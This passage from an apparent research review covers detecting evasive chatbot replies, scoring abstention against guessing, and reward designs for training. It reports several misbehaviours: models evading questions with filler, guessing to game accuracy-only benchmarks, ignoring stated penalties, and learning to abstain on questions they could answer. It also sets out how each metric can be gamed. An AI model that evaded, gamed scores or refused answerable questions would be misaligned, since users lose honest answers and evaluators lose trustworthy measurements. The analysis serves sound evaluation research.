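| Eva-4B | 92.4 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 78.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
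| GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 62.3 | 33.3 | 7.3 | 34.3 |

The top three models score too close together to rank on 1,000 cases, but the table does show that a small model can learn to match large ones on this task. The scores above 90% are less useful than they look because they are for a class that includes open refusals, which are easy to spot.

About half of Eva-4B's 152 errors were direct answers that it labeled intermediate, often because of a hedge. In one case, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, and the executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The annotator labeled this direct, but Eva-4B did not. Eva-4B also made the opposite mistake, classifying a list of specific actions as a direct answer to a question about a quantity. Step 2 of the procedure is meant to prevent this, because a judge who has written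 down "a percentage" should notice that the list doesn't contain one.

### From speakers to model replies

Thomas and colleagues warn that detectors trained on presidential interviews may not work even in other political settings, such as press briefings. Sage and Greco tried training on earnings calls before training on the interviews, but this did not consistently improve performance. Apparently nobody has run any of these detectors on a labelled set of chatbot replies.

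A detector trained on interviews with politicians would probably misjudge some chatbot replies. In Ștefan and Nisioi's Romanian interviews, vague, deflecting and partial answers were much longer than direct ones, so a detector could learn to treat length as a sign of evasion. But chatbots often write long replies even when they answer the question. They are also politer than politicians and seldom attack the question, so a detector that relies on open hostility would miss their evasions. And a chatbot may put the requested number in the middle of several paragraphs of advice, where a detector that judges a reply by its overall impression could overlook it.

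LLM judges have been used to label deflection in model output. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations with users who wanted help breaking unjust or absurd rules. GPT-5.4 sorted the replies into help, hard refusal and deflection. A preliminary check with Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results, but two models can make the same mistakes.

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) compared GPT-4.1's labels with people's. They played harmful spoken requests, many in a mixture of two languages, to nine models that accept speech. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as a refusal, a deflection or "jailbroken", meaning that the model helped with the request. Two people each labelled the same 180 replies, 60 for each of GPT-4.1's labels, which gives 360 comparisons.

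| Judge's label | People: refusal | People: deflection | People: jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 106 | 12 | 2 |
| Deflection | 1 | 103 | 16 |
| Jailbroken | 0 | 23 | 97 |

When the judge reported a deflection, people agreed 86% of the time (103 of 120). It also appears to have found 75% of deflections (103 of 138), but that figure is too flattering. The sample contains equal numbers of each label, whereas in the full results the judge labelled 76.2% of replies as refusals, 18.4% as jailbroken and only 5.4% as deflections. People called 10% of the judge's refusals deflections, and 10% of such a large group is a lot of replies. Weighting each row by how common its label was gives an estimate of the true deflection rate:

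0.762 × 12/120 + 0.054 × 103/120 + 0.184 × 23/120 ≈ 0.16

By this estimate, deflections were about three times as common as the judge reported, and the judge found only about 29% of them. The 16% estimate could easily be off by six points either way because the sample had only 60 replies per label. The sample's mix of languages also differed from the full set's.

The label also differs from deflection as defined here. It required an off-topic reply, which is closer to dodging, and some models may have misinterpreted the request rather than evaded it. The result is evidence that a judge can appear accurate while missing most non-answers of one kind, but it doesn't show how well judges detect polite, on-topic evasion.

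### Swapping the question

Because filler fits many questions, a developer can also test a reply by asking a judge which question it answers. The developer shows the judge the real question and a few others on the same topic, without revealing which is real, and the judge picks one or "none". For the reply about the dog, the alternatives might be "What should I pack for my dog?" and "Which companies run night trains?" A judge would probably pick packing or "none", and either choice shows that the reply missed the real question.

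The alternative questions have to be on the same topic as the original. If they were about cooking, the judge would choose the dog question and the evasive reply would pass. Short answers can fail the test even when they are direct, because "Yes" fits any yes-or-no question and "16" fits many others. The test is therefore best kept for longer replies in which the main procedure has already found nothing. It can help distinguish filler, which fits every question about equally, from deflection, which fits a different question better.

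The evidence for this test is indirect. In Rogers and Norton's debate study, nearly everyone who read the speaker's answer on its own matched it to the right question, so a clear answer reveals its question. Raters also recognized that GenericBot's replies would fit any conversation. Tran and Dinh propose a related check on whether an answer keeps to the question's main subject and the information requested, but did not test it. Some real model replies look like good candidates for the test, such as the remark about heated online discussions in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, which would suit thousands of posts.

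### Asking again

A judge can recognize a vague reply but can't tell from that reply alone whether the model had the information. A direct follow-up question, such as "How much does a dog ticket cost on that train?", gives some evidence.

| Reply to the follow-up | Likely explanation of the first reply |
|---|---|
| The right price | The model could have answered |
| "I don't know" | The model lacked the information and didn't admit it |
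| A wrong price | The model lacked the information and is now guessing |
| More filler | Still unclear |

Even if a model could have given the price the first time, it wasn't necessarily trying to hide it. It may have misunderstood what the user wanted until the follow-up question made it clear. The price may also be a lucky guess, so a developer should ask several times in separate copies of the conversation and compare the replies with a reference answer. If the model can search the web, it may have found the price only after the second question. The developer can check this by turning off the search tool or reading the log.

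This test also seems untried as a way to classify evasive replies, though related experiments show that models can leave a question unanswered even when they are able to answer it. In the *Affective Context* study, models took a position on some opinions when they came from an anonymous person but not when the same text came from the user. In Pattison and colleagues' data, models in 57.5% of cases discussed why a rule didn't deserve obedience but declined to help anyway. Each study either changed the question or examined the content of the first reply, so neither shows how often a plain follow-up would work.

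### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with respectable accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms if evasion is rare. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are evasive. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the evasive replies, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of the others alone. In 1,000 replies, this gives:

| | Evasive | Not evasive | Total |
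|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged replies, 40 (about 30%) are evasive. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase this share only to 34%, while raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 81%. A developer whose model rarely evades questions should therefore reduce false alarms first.

Test sets contain so many evasive answers that they understate how often a detector's flags would be wrong on real calls. Two thirds of the EvasionBench test cases are intermediate or fully evasive. Eva-4B labeled about 79 of the roughly 333 direct answers intermediate, a false-alarm rate of 24%. At that rate, if 11% of answers on real calls were evasive, about two thirds of its flags would be wrong even if it caught every evasive answer. This estimate is rough because the 11% comes from a study that defined evasion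 differently, and it may leave out many answers that would count as intermediate in EvasionBench.

Models can do even worse on rare labels. When GPT-5.2 labelled an answer as partial in Prahallad and colleagues' test, it was right 2% of the time. Partial answers make up about 2% of the competition's training data, so picking answers at random would have worked about as well.

A second detector that checks the flagged replies should help. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 32 of the 40 evasive replies and only 9 or 10 of the 95 false alarms, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the real gain would be smaller, because detectors tend to fail on the same replies. Only about a tenth of Eva-4B's errors were unique to it, and five or six of the top models shared a third of its errors. People would still need to read some of the flagged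 replies.

### Correcting a measured evasion rate

A developer who simply reported the share of flagged replies in the example would publish an evasion rate of 13.5% instead of 5%. Known error rates make it possible to correct this. Let p be the true evasion rate, q the share of replies flagged, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Flags come from evasive replies that the detector catches and from other replies that it flags by mistake:

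q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7 = 0.05, the true rate. The formula works only if s + c is greater than 1, since otherwise the detector does no better than chance.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the specificity. With the same 13.5% of replies flagged, a specificity of 88% would give a corrected rate of 2.2%, and a specificity of 92% would give 7.6%. A developer who estimated a specificity of 90% from 200 human-checked replies could be wrong by about four points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The developer should publish that range with the estimate.

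People can also check random samples of flagged and unflagged replies, then weight the results as in the speech-model calculation. If 30% of the checked flagged replies and 1.2% of the checked unflagged replies are evasive, the estimate is 0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.012, or about 5%. This avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately, but the unflagged sample must be large, since 500 such replies would contain only about six evasive ones.

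Comparing models without a correction understates the difference between them. If one model evades 5% of questions and another 10%, this detector flags 13.5% and 17% of their replies, so the second model looks only slightly worse even though it evades twice as often. The developer should also measure the error rates separately for each model. Without separate rates, a detector that mistakes hedging for evasion, as Eva-4B often did, would make a model that expresses honest doubt look more evasive than one that doesn't.

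## Scoring "I don't know" against a guess

A grader that can tell answers, abstentions and evasions apart still needs a rule for how many points each one gets. If an honest "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, guessing can only raise a model's score. If it earns too much, a model can score well while answering very little.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

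p − λ(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above 0 only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If an abstention earns *a* points instead of 0, the threshold rises to (λ + *a*) / (1 + λ). The table shows how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected score than abstaining.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Abstention earns 0 | Abstention earns 0.2 | Abstention earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
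| λ = 1 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| λ = 9 | 90% | 92% | 95% |

Rewarding abstention and penalizing mistakes therefore have similar effects. Half a point for abstaining, with no penalty for mistakes, gives the same 50% threshold as a penalty of 1 with no reward for abstaining. But a model that abstained on every question would average 0.5 under the first scheme, which could look respectable, and 0 under the second.

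The rule also penalizes overconfidence. At λ = 9, a model that estimates a 95% chance of being right should answer. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, the model loses an average of 1 point per answer (0.8 − 9 × 0.2).

### Why accuracy-only benchmarks reward guessing

Most benchmarks set λ to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent this. They prove that if abstentions and wrong answers both score 0, any answer with some chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining. This also applies to models that can search the web, because guessing is still the better option when a search fails.

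Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. Measured by accuracy, the guessing model scores higher, 64 to 60. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, its score falls to 28, while the abstaining model's stays at 60.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench, mark replies only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score an abstention lower than a reply with some false claims. They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much, because a model that abstains appropriately would still score worse on the main leaderboards.

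They propose changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, and a statement that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the threshold formula rearranged to give the penalty, so t = 0.5 means a penalty of 1 and t = 0.9 a penalty of 9. The paper pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Some school exams have long worked like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

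Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because developers otherwise have to guess how cautious their model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. If the question gives a confidence threshold, the best policy on every test is to answer when confidence is above the threshold and abstain otherwise. Evaluators can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether errors fall as the threshold rises.

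### Objections to stating the penalty

Models may ignore the penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong, and their error rates barely changed as the penalty grew. A model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains averages −1.6 points per question at a penalty of 25, so it would score higher by always abstaining. In a smaller example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

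This is a good reason to doubt that a line in the prompt will change behavior by itself. It counts less against the scoring, which would at least show the problem and give developers a reason to train models to respond to the penalty. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

The penalty is also hard to choose. Ideally it would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm depends on the question and the user, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary. Ordinary users don't state a penalty, so a model could follow the thresholds perfectly on a benchmark and still guess too freely in conversation.

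Finally, three categories don't cover everything a model can write. A biography with forty claims, for example, is hard to score as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" because it treats small and large errors alike and doesn't record degrees of doubt. They suggest that three options are still better than two. That is fair for short factual questions, but the third option doesn't help much with open-ended ones.

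### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Some benchmarks already record abstentions separately but don't penalize errors in the main score. FACTS Parametric, part of the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, consists of 2,104 short factual questions, such as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene, which models must answer without searching the web. The questions reflect what many users want to know, and the researchers kept only those that five open models all failed to answer.

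The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, or as unknown if it can't tell whether the reply matches the reference answer. From these grades, the benchmark calculates:

- accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly
- attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly
- the harmonic mean of the two, which the benchmark calls F1

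The table gives results for five of the fifteen models. The last column, which is not part of the benchmark, subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This is equivalent to setting λ = 1, with the few "unknown" grades counted as wrong.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Not attempted (%) | Attempted accuracy (%) | Harmonic mean (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 54.2 |
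| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 29.9 | 47.4 | 39.0 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 24.2 | −0.4 |

OpenAI's o3 scores higher than its successor GPT-5 on accuracy, but the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5 is ahead on the other two measures because it abstained seven times as often and gave about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 41 for o3. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.13 points, GPT-5 has the higher total.

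The choice of penalty matters even more for GPT-5 mini. It ranks fourteenth of fifteen on accuracy, seventh with a penalty of 1, and second with a penalty of 9, although it answers few questions correctly. With a penalty of 9, all fifteen models would score below one that always abstained. The models' instructions didn't mention a penalty, so these recalculated scores describe their behavior on an accuracy test. They might have abstained more often under different instructions.

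A single score can't separate knowledge from caution, so it is better to publish the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and not attempted. Readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their purpose.

### How to game each metric

A model can raise its accuracy by guessing on every question it would otherwise skip. If GPT-5 had guessed on the 13.3% of questions it skipped and been right on only a tenth of them, it would have matched o3's accuracy of 57.0%. It would also have answered another 12% of all questions wrongly.

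Attempted accuracy has the opposite weakness. A model that answered one easy question correctly and abstained on the other 2,103 would score 100%.

The harmonic mean blocks that trick, since the same model would get about 0.1%, but it still rewards a good deal of guessing. If C is the share of correct replies and n the share not attempted, the harmonic mean simplifies to

F = 2C / (2 − n)

Answering one more question raises F whenever the chance of being right is above F/2. This threshold is about 30% for GPT-5, so guesses that are wrong two times out of three would have improved its score. For GPT-5 mini, the threshold is only 12%. A weak model can therefore raise its score with less accurate guesses than a strong one can, which is hard to justify if the aim is to discourage false statements.

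With an explicit penalty, the evaluator sets the same threshold for every model. A model can still get a score of 0 by abstaining on everything, so a benchmark should also report how many questions each model answered.

### Where evasive replies go

All of this assumes that every reply is a clear answer or a clear abstention. The evasive paragraph about Austria's voting age is neither, and it should count as not attempted.

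Cheng and colleagues adapted their grades from the instructions for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. SimpleQA grades a reply as "not attempted" if it leaves out the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it, so filler gets the same grade as "I don't know". A hedged reply can be correct if it contains the right answer and nothing that conflicts with it, but a wrong answer is still incorrect when hedged.

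Even with this rule, filler gets the same 0 points as honest abstention, and more if the grader sometimes accepts it as correct. If the grader does this 3% of the time and never marks filler incorrect, filler earns 0.03 points on average, whatever the penalty. Raising λ from 1 to 9 would make this worse, because a model should then avoid answering whenever it is less than about 90% sure, and filler would score higher than "I don't know" on all of those questions. A heavier penalty for wrong answers can therefore increase evasion unless the grader scores evasion below abstention.

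In Mohamadi and colleagues' scoring of logic puzzles, the model had to put either a solution or "I don't know" in a marked answer field. A reply with a missing or malformed answer lost half as many points as a wrong one, and a vague paragraph would presumably count as missing or malformed. The method is harder to apply to ordinary conversation, where a fixed answer field would be awkward.

A reply that lists several candidates needs its own rule. Suppose a model gives a 45% chance to 16, 40% to 18 and 15% to 21, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Its best single guess has an expected score of −0.10, so it should abstain. If the grader accepts any reply that contains the right number, "16 or 18" has an expected score of 0.70. If the grader gives half a point when one of the two is right, the expected score is still 0.28. SimpleQA marks a reply incorrect if it names both a right and a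 wrong candidate. A gentler option is to score each candidate as if it were the only one and take the average, which gives an expected score of −0.15 in this example. An average cannot exceed its highest value, so listing candidates never has a better expected score than giving only the most likely one.

Neither rule gives credit for what the user learns from a reply that is true but too broad, or from "16 or 18", which tells the user that the answer isn't 21. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date, and the second may be the most precise thing a model can honestly say. The simplest solution is to state the required precision in the question. FACTS Parametric mostly does this, and it accepts any boiling point for triphosgene from 203 to 206 °C.

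In longer replies, the position of the answer also matters. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims. Reviewers checked whether each reply opened with a direct and accurate answer, whether it accurately analyzed the claim or its sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply that met all three criteria was rated a "debunk", and one that met none was rated a complete failure. Any other reply was rated "muddled", which also counted as failing. In one muddled reply, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

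Google objected that many of the "failed" replies, including some from its own search summaries, gave useful context and links. That may well be true, but a user who asks whether something happened needs to know whether it did, so evaluators should credit context separately, if at all.

### Chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard's audits of commercial chatbots offer some evidence of what happens when models abstain less. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard argues that the two changes are linked because chatbots had gained web search and drew on unreliable sites instead of declining to answer.

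Debunks rose as well, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard counts non-responses as failures and reports that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on the penalty for a false claim. With 1 point for a debunk, 0 for a non-response and −λ for a false claim, the total is 51 − 18λ in 2024 and 65 − 35λ in 2025. The later chatbots score higher if λ is below about 0.82 and lower if it is above.

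The trend is less consistent in the audits in between. These figures come from the monthly reports for July through November 2024 and for March, April and July 2025, and from the anniversary audit. The last debunk figure is what remains after subtracting the false claims.

| Audit | False claim repeated (%) | Non-response (%) | Debunk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
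| September 2024 | 18 | 20 | 62 |
| October 2024 | 25 | 22 | 54 |
| November 2024 | 27 | 18 | 56 |
| March 2025 | 31 | 11 | 58 |
| April 2025 | 28 | 13 | 58 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

The rise in false claims looks larger when measured from August 2024 than from July 2024. From July, false claims rose by only 5 points, while debunks rose by 24. Non-responses fell by 11 points between August and September 2024 without any rise in false claims. By July 2025, non-responses were down to 5%, yet the false-claim rate was close to its lowest. That rate then rose by 15 points in a month, and the loss of the remaining 5 points of non-responses can explain at most a third of the increase. Across these nine audits, months with fewer non-responses tended to have more false claims, but the correlation (about −0.4) is weak enough to be due to chance.

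Changes in the news are a likely cause of the swings. NewsGuard suggests that chatbots did well in July 2025 partly because there were fewer fast-moving stories that no one had fact-checked yet. Each audit uses about ten false claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats as true adds about 10 points to the average.

Web search may have led chatbots to repeat more false claims even without making them more willing to answer. According to The Decoder, the search-based chatbot Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so its later errors could not have replaced non-responses. A year later, it repeated false claims in almost half of its replies, which accounts for nearly 5 of the 17 percentage points by which the average across ten chatbots rose. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies made their chatbots answer more prompts and gave them web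 access during the same year, and the audits can't separate the effects of the two changes.

NewsGuard's prompts also differ from ordinary questions. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, they include innocent questions, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and requests from someone trying to spread it. During the 2024 US election campaign, VOA reported that about 70% of the repeated falsehoods were responses to that last kind of prompt. Declining to write propaganda is a good reply, but NewsGuard counts it as a failure, so some of the non-responses that later disappeared were probably justified refusals rather than abstentions.

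The more recent figures are somewhat better. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims a little more than 28% of the time. In the test with NPR in July 2026, six chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims, but that test was easier than the regular audits because it left out the malicious prompts. The audits are consistent with chatbots giving more wrong answers as well as more right ones when they stop abstaining, but they don't establish how many of the extra falsehoods came from that change.

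## Training against evasion without rewarding false confidence

A developer who can tell answers, abstentions and evasions apart can use those labels to train a model. The model should answer when it can and say plainly what it doesn't know, without filler. If a user asks whether dogs may travel on a night train and what a ticket costs, a model that knows only that dogs are allowed should reply, "Yes, but I don't know the price."

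Developers already ask for something like this in their published guidelines. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its models' behavior, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) reject "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people. They also call for the model to acknowledge ignorance. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false premises. Training achieves these goals only if the reward also favors them.

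### Why a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

Group-relative training, in which the model writes several replies and the program compares each reward with the group's average, usually has one more step. The program divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

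*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards. The binary reward gives +1 to a right answer and −1 to anything else. The three-way reward is the same except that it gives 0 to an abstention.

Suppose a model answers the question about Austria's voting age four times, once correctly with "16", twice with wrong ages and once with "I don't know". Under the binary scheme, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The abstention has an advantage of −0.58, the same as each wrong answer. Under the three-way scheme, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The abstention now has an advantage of +0.30, while each wrong answer has −0.90.

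The table gives the abstention's advantage in this group and two others.

| Group of four replies | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 abstention | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | 0 | +1.73 |

The binary reward discourages abstention whenever the group contains a right answer and never encourages it, so abstentions gradually disappear. The three-way reward encourages abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% confidence threshold that a penalty of 1 for wrong answers implies.

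Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. These are Llama's results on the CRAG test questions, with the web pages provided.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave half as many wrong answers as the one trained with the binary reward, but its accuracy was 3.7 points lower. It scores higher overall if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.18 points. On the hardest questions, where almost no method found the right answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary-reward model was wrong nearly every time.

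The model's abstentions also remained sensible in another subject, school mathematics, where it abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right. A model fine-tuned on examples labelled "I don't know" abstained on 91.3% of the same problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions −0.5 or +0.5 points, and concluded that 0 is best. However, they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is also how the 0-point reward scores replies. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2.

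The experiment left little room for evasion. Each model had to put its final answer in a marked box, and the judge had instructions to fail any prediction that did not answer the question, so a vague paragraph would probably have counted as wrong. The researchers did not report how often the models gave such answers.

### An adjustable penalty

A fixed penalty of 1 for wrong answers does not suit every use. Mohamadi and colleagues found that leading models ignored penalties stated in a prompt. They also trained models with the penalty built into the reward. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the three-way reward but makes the penalty for wrong answers, λ, adjustable.

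Researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles with different values of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on roughly 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and gave wrong answers no more than 3% of the time. With λ = 10, fewer than 1% of its answers were wrong. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything.

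The trade-off was milder on competition mathematics, where a larger model, Qwen3.5 4B, started with higher accuracy. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. A λ of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% with little loss of correct ones, which stayed at 87.6%.

A developer would prefer one model that adjusts to a penalty given in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model by varying the penalty at random, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. Models evidently learn to abstain at one level of risk more easily than they learn to adjust to a level given in the prompt.

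A program can also detect explicit abstentions and try again. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 puzzle model up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. A filler reply would have counted as an answer and ended the search.

### When abstaining takes over

The three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain on questions it could answer. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, every abstention has a positive advantage, even if the model could have answered correctly with more attempts. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. The paper calls the result an "abstention trap". In one run with small batches, the model quickly reached 100% abstention. Every reply then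 earned the same reward, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can get stuck before it reaches 100%. Suppose it first decides whether to answer, with probability p. The size of an update to that decision is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model should pull p back up, but its pull on the decision shrinks by the same factor, so both forces fade together.

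According to their analysis, this collapse requires three conditions:

- answering every question would lose points on average
- abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose
- the decision depends on parameters that all questions share, so that losses on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones

The average reward rises from below zero toward zero as the model falls silent, so the training curve looks like progress.

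Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. Across 500 of the easier questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

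A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, gave almost no answers for about 6,000 more, and then recovered. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a faster recovery in their λ = 10 puzzle model, whose abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped early could mistake a temporary collapse for a permanent one, but waiting thousands of updates for a recovery that may not come uses a lot of compute.

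### Does this contradict TruthRL?

Wei and colleagues say that their models abstained more because they recognized what they didn't know. When Gao and colleagues trained the same two models with the same reward on other questions, the models became excessively cautious. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its penalty was only 1 and because a model with web pages to consult could probably gain points by answering every training question.

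A third study allows a rough check. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions. The table shows models from the three studies that were trained with 0 points for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, without earlier fine-tuning on abstention. All results are on test questions from the same dataset as the training questions. The third column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers before training, when the models could already abstain.

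| Questions | Model | Right minus wrong, before | Abstained after training (%) | Change in right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen3 4B | +38.1 | 16.0 | −9.7 |
| CRAG with web pages | Qwen2.5 7B | +10.6 | 32.3 | +1.4 |
| CRAG with web pages | Llama 3.1 8B | +5.3 | 24.0 | +7.8 |
| Medical | Granite 3.3 2B | −3.8 | 78.0 | −29.8 |
| CRAG without web pages | Llama 3.1 8B | −4.4 | 45.0 | −1.4 |
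| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | −16.6 | 53.6 | −3.8 |
| CRAG without web pages | Qwen2.5 7B | −17.4 | 66.4 | −5.7 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | −21.5 | 83.0 | −11.1 |

The models that started above zero abstained on at most a third of questions after training, and those that started below zero abstained on 45% or more. Four other models that Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG follow the same pattern. This fits Che and colleagues' first condition, although Llama without web pages started below zero and still kept nearly all its right answers. Some of the difference is appropriate, because a model that knows less should abstain more, but Granite lost almost two thirds of its right answers, which is hard to justify. The comparison uses test results in place of results on the training questions, and the medical test had only about 100 questions.

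Grader quality matters for the same reason. When Wei and colleagues replaced the LLM judge with simple matching rules, their model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got none right. The rules presumably rejected many correct answers worded differently from the reference, so answering rarely earned points.

Jha and colleagues also had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics, where Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training. Reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left the rate at zero because there were too few abstentions to reinforce. When they first fine-tuned the model on examples with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", and lowered the abstention reward to −0.5, it abstained on 39% of questions. Wrong answers fell to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% originally to 35%.

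### Two ways to repair the reward

KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, adjusts the reward according to whether any reply in a group is right. If at least one is, the method treats the question as answerable and gives −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers. If none is, an abstention gets +1.

This change would not remove the trap by itself. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, rewards of −1 and +1 produce the same advantages as −1 and 0 once the program divides by the standard deviation. KARL therefore has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, which gives abstentions no advantage over wrong answers. In the second, all questions use the new reward.

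| Model on Natural Questions | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new reward in one stage | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
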